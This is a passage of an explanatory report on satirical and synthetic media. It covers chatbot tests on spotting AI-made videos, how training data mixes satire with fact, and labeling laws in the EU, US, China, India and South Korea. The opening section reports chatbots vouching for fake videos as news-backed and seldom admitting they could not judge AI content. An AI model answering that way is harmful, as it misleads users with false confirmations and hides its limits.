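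|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

In this test, one video falsely claimed that Pakistan had sent fighter jets to Iran. Its Sora logo was there to show that the video was synthetic, but the logo made it look more official to Grok. Grok mistook the logo for the name of a news outlet and said the video seemed to be a news segment from "Sora News".

In most cases, though, the logo helped. The chatbots usually cited it as evidence, and they seemed to search more thoroughly for fact-checks when they saw it. Without it, ChatGPT and Gemini both said news sources supported a fake video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. A chatbot can therefore find real reports on a subject and treat them as confirmation of an invented scene.

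Chomnalez and Marchl counted refusals as failures and included no real videos, so their test didn't measure how often the chatbots would call genuine footage fake. The results are almost a year old. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT couldn't determine whether content was AI-generated, but ChatGPT mentioned this in only 2.5 percent of the tests. Gemini correctly identified all five images from Google's generator after the testers removed the visible watermark, which suggests chatbots do better when they can use a specialized tool.

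### What a model remembers from training

A chatbot can also repeat a joke without searching, if the joke was in its training data. Developers usually train language models on huge numbers of documents without labeling their sources, as Ahdritz and Kleiman explain. A model has to infer from the style whether a document came from an encyclopedia or a humor site. That is hard with deadpan satire, especially when the disclaimer is on another page.

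One possible remedy is to put the web address at the top of each document during training. Researchers have tried this with small models, and Ahdritz and Kleiman think larger models trained this way could become better at judging sources.

An experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023) gives some reason for optimism. Researchers trained a model on text in which two invented news sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews", gave conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots. The text also included unattributed examples that matched one source more often than the other. The model gave the more reliable source's answers in every version of the experiment.

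This shows that a model can learn to discount a named source, but it wasn't a test of text marked as fiction, and the conditions were unusually favorable. The source's name came right before every description, and the training text contained evidence about which source was right. A joke from the *Gull* might appear in training data once with the site's name and many times without it, with no evidence that the mayor never charged anybody for a bench.

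## What does the law ask of people who publish satire and synthetic fiction?

Most laws on synthetic media regulate whoever makes or first publishes a fake, but satire usually deceives people only after someone else reshares it. Suppose the *Harbor Gull* posts its clip of the mayor collecting coins from a park bench, labeled as satire made with AI. A stranger then reposts the clip without the label, with the caption "Happening right now on Elm Street". Whether either of them has broken the law depends on the country, and in many countries possibly neither has.

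### Europe's lighter duty for obvious satire

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act divides labeling duties between two groups. "Providers", the companies that offer AI generators, must put a machine-readable mark in everything the generators produce. "Deployers", the people and organizations that use generators professionally, must tell the public when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. The Act defines deepfakes broadly, to include realistic animals, objects and places.

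The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 50* has a separate clause that covers satire. It requires a disclosure for a deepfake in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", but one that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work".

These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that generators already on the market got until December 2 to start marking their output. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) traces this delay to the AI Omnibus, a law that amended the Act. Deployers got no extra time, but they don't have to label anything generated before August 2.

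The lighter duty for satire applies only if the work is "evidently" satirical. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't binding, interpret this strictly, so the lighter duty doesn't apply if the audience might be unsure whether something is satire. Exaggeration helps to make satire evident, as does publication in a place known for jokes. A deepfake that both informs and entertains needs the ordinary label.

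This rule is hard on deadpan parody, because the more closely a clip imitates the news, the less evident the joke is. It does require the stronger label on the clips people are most likely to mistake for fact. But Poe's law suggests that satirists will often misjudge what is evident to strangers, and a publisher who guesses wrong can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, though authorities can take a small company's size into account.

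The test for a deepfake is whether it would look authentic to the audience the deployer can reasonably foresee, including children and people who know little about AI. The maker's intentions don't affect the result. The guidelines exclude elephants driving cars as too unrealistic to mislead anyone. A video of a kangaroo holding a boarding pass is a closer case but probably counts, since kangaroos exist and some viewers believed it.

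A voluntary code of practice explains how to label deepfakes. For an ordinary deepfake, the deployer should put an "AI" icon or an equivalent label in the picture itself, or display it so that it appears to be there. In a video, the label should appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, partly because people take screenshots and cut clips. For evident satire, the label can instead go beside the video, in the credits or in the accompanying description, as long as viewers can see it without clicking anything.

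The lighter rule lets satirists label their work without spoiling the joke, but it also lets them put the label where copying is most likely to remove it. A caption beside the *Gull*'s clip would satisfy the code, but the stranger would lose it by downloading the video. The code encourages publishers to work with platforms to keep labels attached, but doesn't require them to.

AI-written articles come under a separate rule, which has no satire clause. Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the guidelines, the review must include checking the facts, so having a human editor may not be enough for a humor site to qualify for this exception. It is unclear what fact-checking would mean for an article whose claims are all deliberately false.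 The guidelines also count communicating opinions as informing, which satire usually does, so the *Gull* might struggle to argue that it doesn't publish to inform.

### Europe has no labeling duty for the person who reshares

Someone who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer. The European Commission gives the example of a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. In its May draft, the Commission had instead written that a deepfake available to the public should not count as purely personal. The final version exempts both amateur satirists and amateur hoaxers from the duty.

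The exclusion doesn't cover activity that is professional or regularly earns money. The *Gull* sells ads, so it would have to label its clip. Being American wouldn't exempt it, because the guidelines cover foreign deployers who foresee that their work will reach people in the EU, and give posting on the open internet as an example.

The stranger who reposts the clip has no duty under Article 50, even if they repost it for work, because they aren't a deployer. Deployers are people who use an AI system, and the guidelines exclude anyone who only passes on content that others made. A news channel that broadcast the unlabeled clip wouldn't be a deployer either. The guidelines "strongly" encourage such distributors to preserve labels, and other laws, such as those on broadcasting or defamation, may still apply to them.

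The *Gull* isn't responsible for the stranger's repost, because deployers don't have to consider resharing beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee. This is fair to the *Gull*, but it means Article 50 places no duty on anyone when the joke becomes a false report.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills the gap. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, and lists prominent labels on deceptive media as one way to do so. These labels can cover media made without AI, such as a staged sketch. But the duty is to manage risks in general, so a platform that misses the stranger's post hasn't necessarily broken the law.

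### American courts and *The Onion*'s brief

In the United States, the First Amendment protects parody even when it is cruel. The leading case is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), about a fake liquor ad in which the preacher Jerry Falwell seemed to describe having sex with his mother in an outhouse. The Supreme Court ruled that public figures can't collect damages for the distress a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or recklessly published anyway. A jury had already found that nobody could reasonably take the ad as fact. (It helped that small print at the bottom said it was a parody.)

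The best-known argument against requiring such small print comes from *Novak v. Parma*. In 2016 Anthony Novak created a Facebook page imitating that of the police department in Parma, Ohio. One post advertised jobs and strongly encouraged minorities not to apply. The page was online for roughly 12 hours, and about a dozen people called the police about it. When the department posted a warning, Novak copied it onto his page and deleted comments that identified the page as fake. The police arrested him, and he spent four days in jail before a jury acquitted him of disrupting police operations.

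Novak sued, but in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that the officers were immune because they could reasonably have believed that copying the warning and deleting the comments weren't protected speech. Novak asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and *The Onion* filed a brief supporting him.

The brief argued that parody works by convincing people at first that it is real. Readers start an article that looks like a news report, notice that something is wrong, and realize that the author is also mocking the form. A disclaimer at the top prevents that initial belief. The brief demonstrated this by opening like an ordinary legal document and then claiming that *The Onion* had 4.3 trillion daily readers. It also cited people and organizations that *The Onion* had fooled, including Congressman Fleming and the Fars News Agency, and argued that the law should protect jokes that a reasonable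 reader would understand, even if some people don't.

*The Onion*'s brief overstated what the appeals court had done, since the ruling gave police officers immunity and didn't order anyone to add a disclaimer. The brief also makes Novak's case sound more sympathetic than it is. He left out a disclaimer and also removed other people's explanations that the page was a joke. That still seems a poor reason to jail someone for four days. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, so it has never ruled on *The Onion*'s argument.

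### California's disclaimer

California passed two laws on election deepfakes in 2024, after Christopher Kohls published his parody of Kamala Harris's campaign ad. One of them, AB 2839, prohibited deceptive synthetic media that was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, and let anyone who received such media sue. According to *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025), people could be sued for reposting as well as posting.

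AB 2839 allowed satire only if it carried a notice that it "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The notice had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the picture and, in a video, stay on screen throughout. In the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, Kohls's lawyers say that the legislature replaced an earlier exception for satire with this requirement, and that the notice wouldn't fit on his videos.

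Kohls, *The Babylon Bee* and another satirist sued. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the law in October 2024 and ruled for the plaintiffs in August 2025 (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025).

Mendez agreed with the state that protecting elections is a compelling goal and that deepfakes threaten it. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must also use the least restrictive means, and he found several less restrictive options. California could have targeted lies about when and where to vote, or allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue. It could also have relied on fact-checks and tools such as X's Community Notes, which the plaintiffs' expert said already worked on a large scale. The expert's view seems optimistic, since many posts never get a note or get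 one late.

Mendez also found the law one-sided, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. He thought it was too vague for satirists to know whether they were breaking it. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and anger others, so whether it "harms" the candidate depends on the viewer. When Mendez asked whether the law covered the Harris parody, the state's lawyer took no position, even though that video had prompted the law.

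Mendez reached much the same conclusion about the notice as *The Onion*. He found that it would fill the whole screen in many videos, and that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". The state suggested dropping the size rule and keeping the notice. Mendez refused because the remaining law would require labels from satirists but not from people who made serious fakes to deceive voters.

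The size of the notice is a strong reason to reject this law, but the argument that labels ruin the joke is weaker as a general rule. Kohls had called his Harris video a parody in his own posts, and the *Bee* openly calls itself satire, so they evidently think a joke can carry some kinds of label and still be funny. *The Onion* and Mendez mainly object to a compulsory announcement inside the work or in front of it. An account name or a line on an "About" page intrudes much less, but is much easier to lose when someone copies the joke.

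Mendez's order protects only the three plaintiffs. Another satirist sued under AB 2839 could cite his reasoning, but other judges wouldn't have to follow it.

The second law, AB 2655, regulated large platforms instead of satirists. It required platforms to let Californians report deceptive election content, then to remove or label it. It exempted satire, but platforms would have had to decide what counted as satire. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025 without ruling on free speech. He relied on Section 230, a federal law that keeps websites and their users from being treated as the publisher of what someone else posted.

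California appealed. In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), filed in March, lawyers for the *Bee*, Kohls and the video site Rumble argue that the law encourages platforms to remove too much. The brief is advocacy, but the incentive is real because a platform gains little by defending a user's joke in court.

### Hawaii and Minnesota

Hawaii's Act 191 could have affected people who reshare carelessly. The law made it illegal to "recklessly distribute" deceptive media in disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted, unless the media carried a disclaimer, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). A first offense could bring a $1,000 fine and 30 days in jail, and a second a year in prison, according to *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii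 Law* (2026) in The Federalist, a conservative magazine that strongly opposed the law.

In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down on January 30, 2026, and repeated Mendez's sentence about killing the joke. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomes the ruling as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

Minnesota's law has survived so far, and of the three laws it comes closest to regulating the person who shares. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* explains that sharing a deepfake within 90 days of an election or party convention is a crime if the person knows it is fake and intends to harm a candidate or influence the result. The law therefore doesn't apply to someone who shares a video believing it is real.

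Kohls and a state legislator challenged this law too. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino found that Kohls was in no real danger of prosecution, because he labels his videos as parody and the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (MLex, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld her refusal to block the law. The appeals court decided only whether to suspend the law while the case continued, not whether it is constitutional.

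X sued separately over Minnesota's deepfake law. Judge Provinzino rejected its claim that Section 230 overrides the law. Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, reports that X hadn't shown that the law could harm it. X's free speech claim is still pending but on hold, according to FindLaw.

If Provinzino's reading is right, a voluntary label protects a satirist in Minnesota, and a stranger who knowingly removes it to hurt a candidate could be committing a crime. That distinction suits stolen satire, but it is hard to enforce because prosecutors would have to prove what the stranger knew. The law also does nothing about the many people who reshare jokes in good faith.

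### China, India and South Korea

China's labeling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, have no exception for satire and cover more stages of an item's circulation than Europe's do. Providers of AI generators must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and add a visible one where the content could confuse the public. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one. If there is no label but the platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI. The rules also prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, altering or hiding a label, or giving others a tool to do so.

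A separate Chinese notice from July 2023, which concerns fiction rather than AI, requires platforms to make independent accounts prominently label videos with invented plots or acted scenes. This is the only rule discussed here that would clearly have covered the Maithili wedding sketch, which used real actors and no AI. But China censors political speech, and the rule also gives officials a reason to act against a satirist whose only offense is a missing label.

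India's rules on synthetic media took effect on February 20, 2026, and apply mainly to platforms and generators. Generators must label realistic synthetic media and include metadata that shows where it came from, and can't let users remove either. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with software, and label it if it is synthetic. A platform that knowingly lets violations through can lose its legal protection for what users post.

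The government dropped a proposal that the label cover at least 10 percent of the picture, which would have raised the same objection as California's notice. The final rules exempt routine editing and some educational material but not satire, although a cartoonish fake that nobody could mistake for reality falls outside the definition. Platforms have only three hours to remove content after a court or government order, which leaves little time to check whether a post is a joke.

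South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and its treatment of art resembles Europe's. Companies that offer AI products must clearly disclose realistic synthetic media, but for artistic or creative works they can do so in a way that doesn't interfere with people's enjoyment. The Act doesn't mention satire, though much of it would presumably count as creative expression. The duty doesn't apply to people who only use an AI tool, including video makers. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

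Korean election law is much stricter. Since January 2024 it has banned making or distributing campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labeled. A satirist whose deepfake counted as campaigning could not legally publish it during that period.

### Who would be liable for the stranger's repost?

The table applies these rules to the *Gull*'s clip, assuming no election is near. It leaves out general laws, such as defamation law, except where Section 230 affects them.

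| | The *Gull* | The stranger | The platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Must disclose the use of AI, in a light form if the satire is evident | No duty under the AI Act | The largest must manage risks, and may use labels to do so |
| United States | No general duty to label | Potentially liable for the false caption, less likely for the clip | Section 230 usually protects it |
| China | Must declare the use of AI and mark the clip as fiction | Must declare AI content, and can't maliciously remove a label | Must check for labels and add missing ones |
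| India | Must declare the clip on large networks | Must declare the clip on large networks | Large networks must check and label it |
| South Korea | No duty as a user of an AI tool | No duty under the AI Basic Act | No duty unless it offers the AI tool |

In the United States, the stranger's caption matters more than the missing label. Section 230 protects users as well as websites from liability for other people's content, and California's highest court ruled in 2006 that this covers a person who reposts someone else's article. The stranger wrote the words "Happening right now on Elm Street", so Section 230 doesn't cover them. The mayor would still have to show that the caption damaged his reputation and that the stranger knew it was false or seriously doubted it. A cousin who believed the clip would almost certainly win.

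The result would change if the mayor were a candidate in an approaching election. In Minnesota, the stranger could be prosecuted for knowingly using the clip to hurt the mayor. Under AB 2839, the *Gull* could also be sued if its label was too small, even though it had told its audience the truth.

The Chinese ban on removing labels comes closest to covering what the stranger did, but it applies only if the removal was malicious. If the stranger saved the video from a page where the label was in the caption, it would be hard to show that anyone deliberately removed the label. The duty to declare AI content is broader, but it is less clear how it applies to someone who doesn't know the clip is synthetic.

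In the United States, the *Gull* might do better with copyright law. If the stranger were instead a website owner who republished one of its written articles to earn money from ads, the *Gull* could sue for the copying. Federal law also prohibits removing an author's name or similar information from a work to hide infringement. That is about as close as American law gets to a ban on removing the source from satire. But copyright law helps only if the *Gull* owns a copyright. American copyright requires a human author, so the article its staff wrote would qualify, but the clip its generator made might not.
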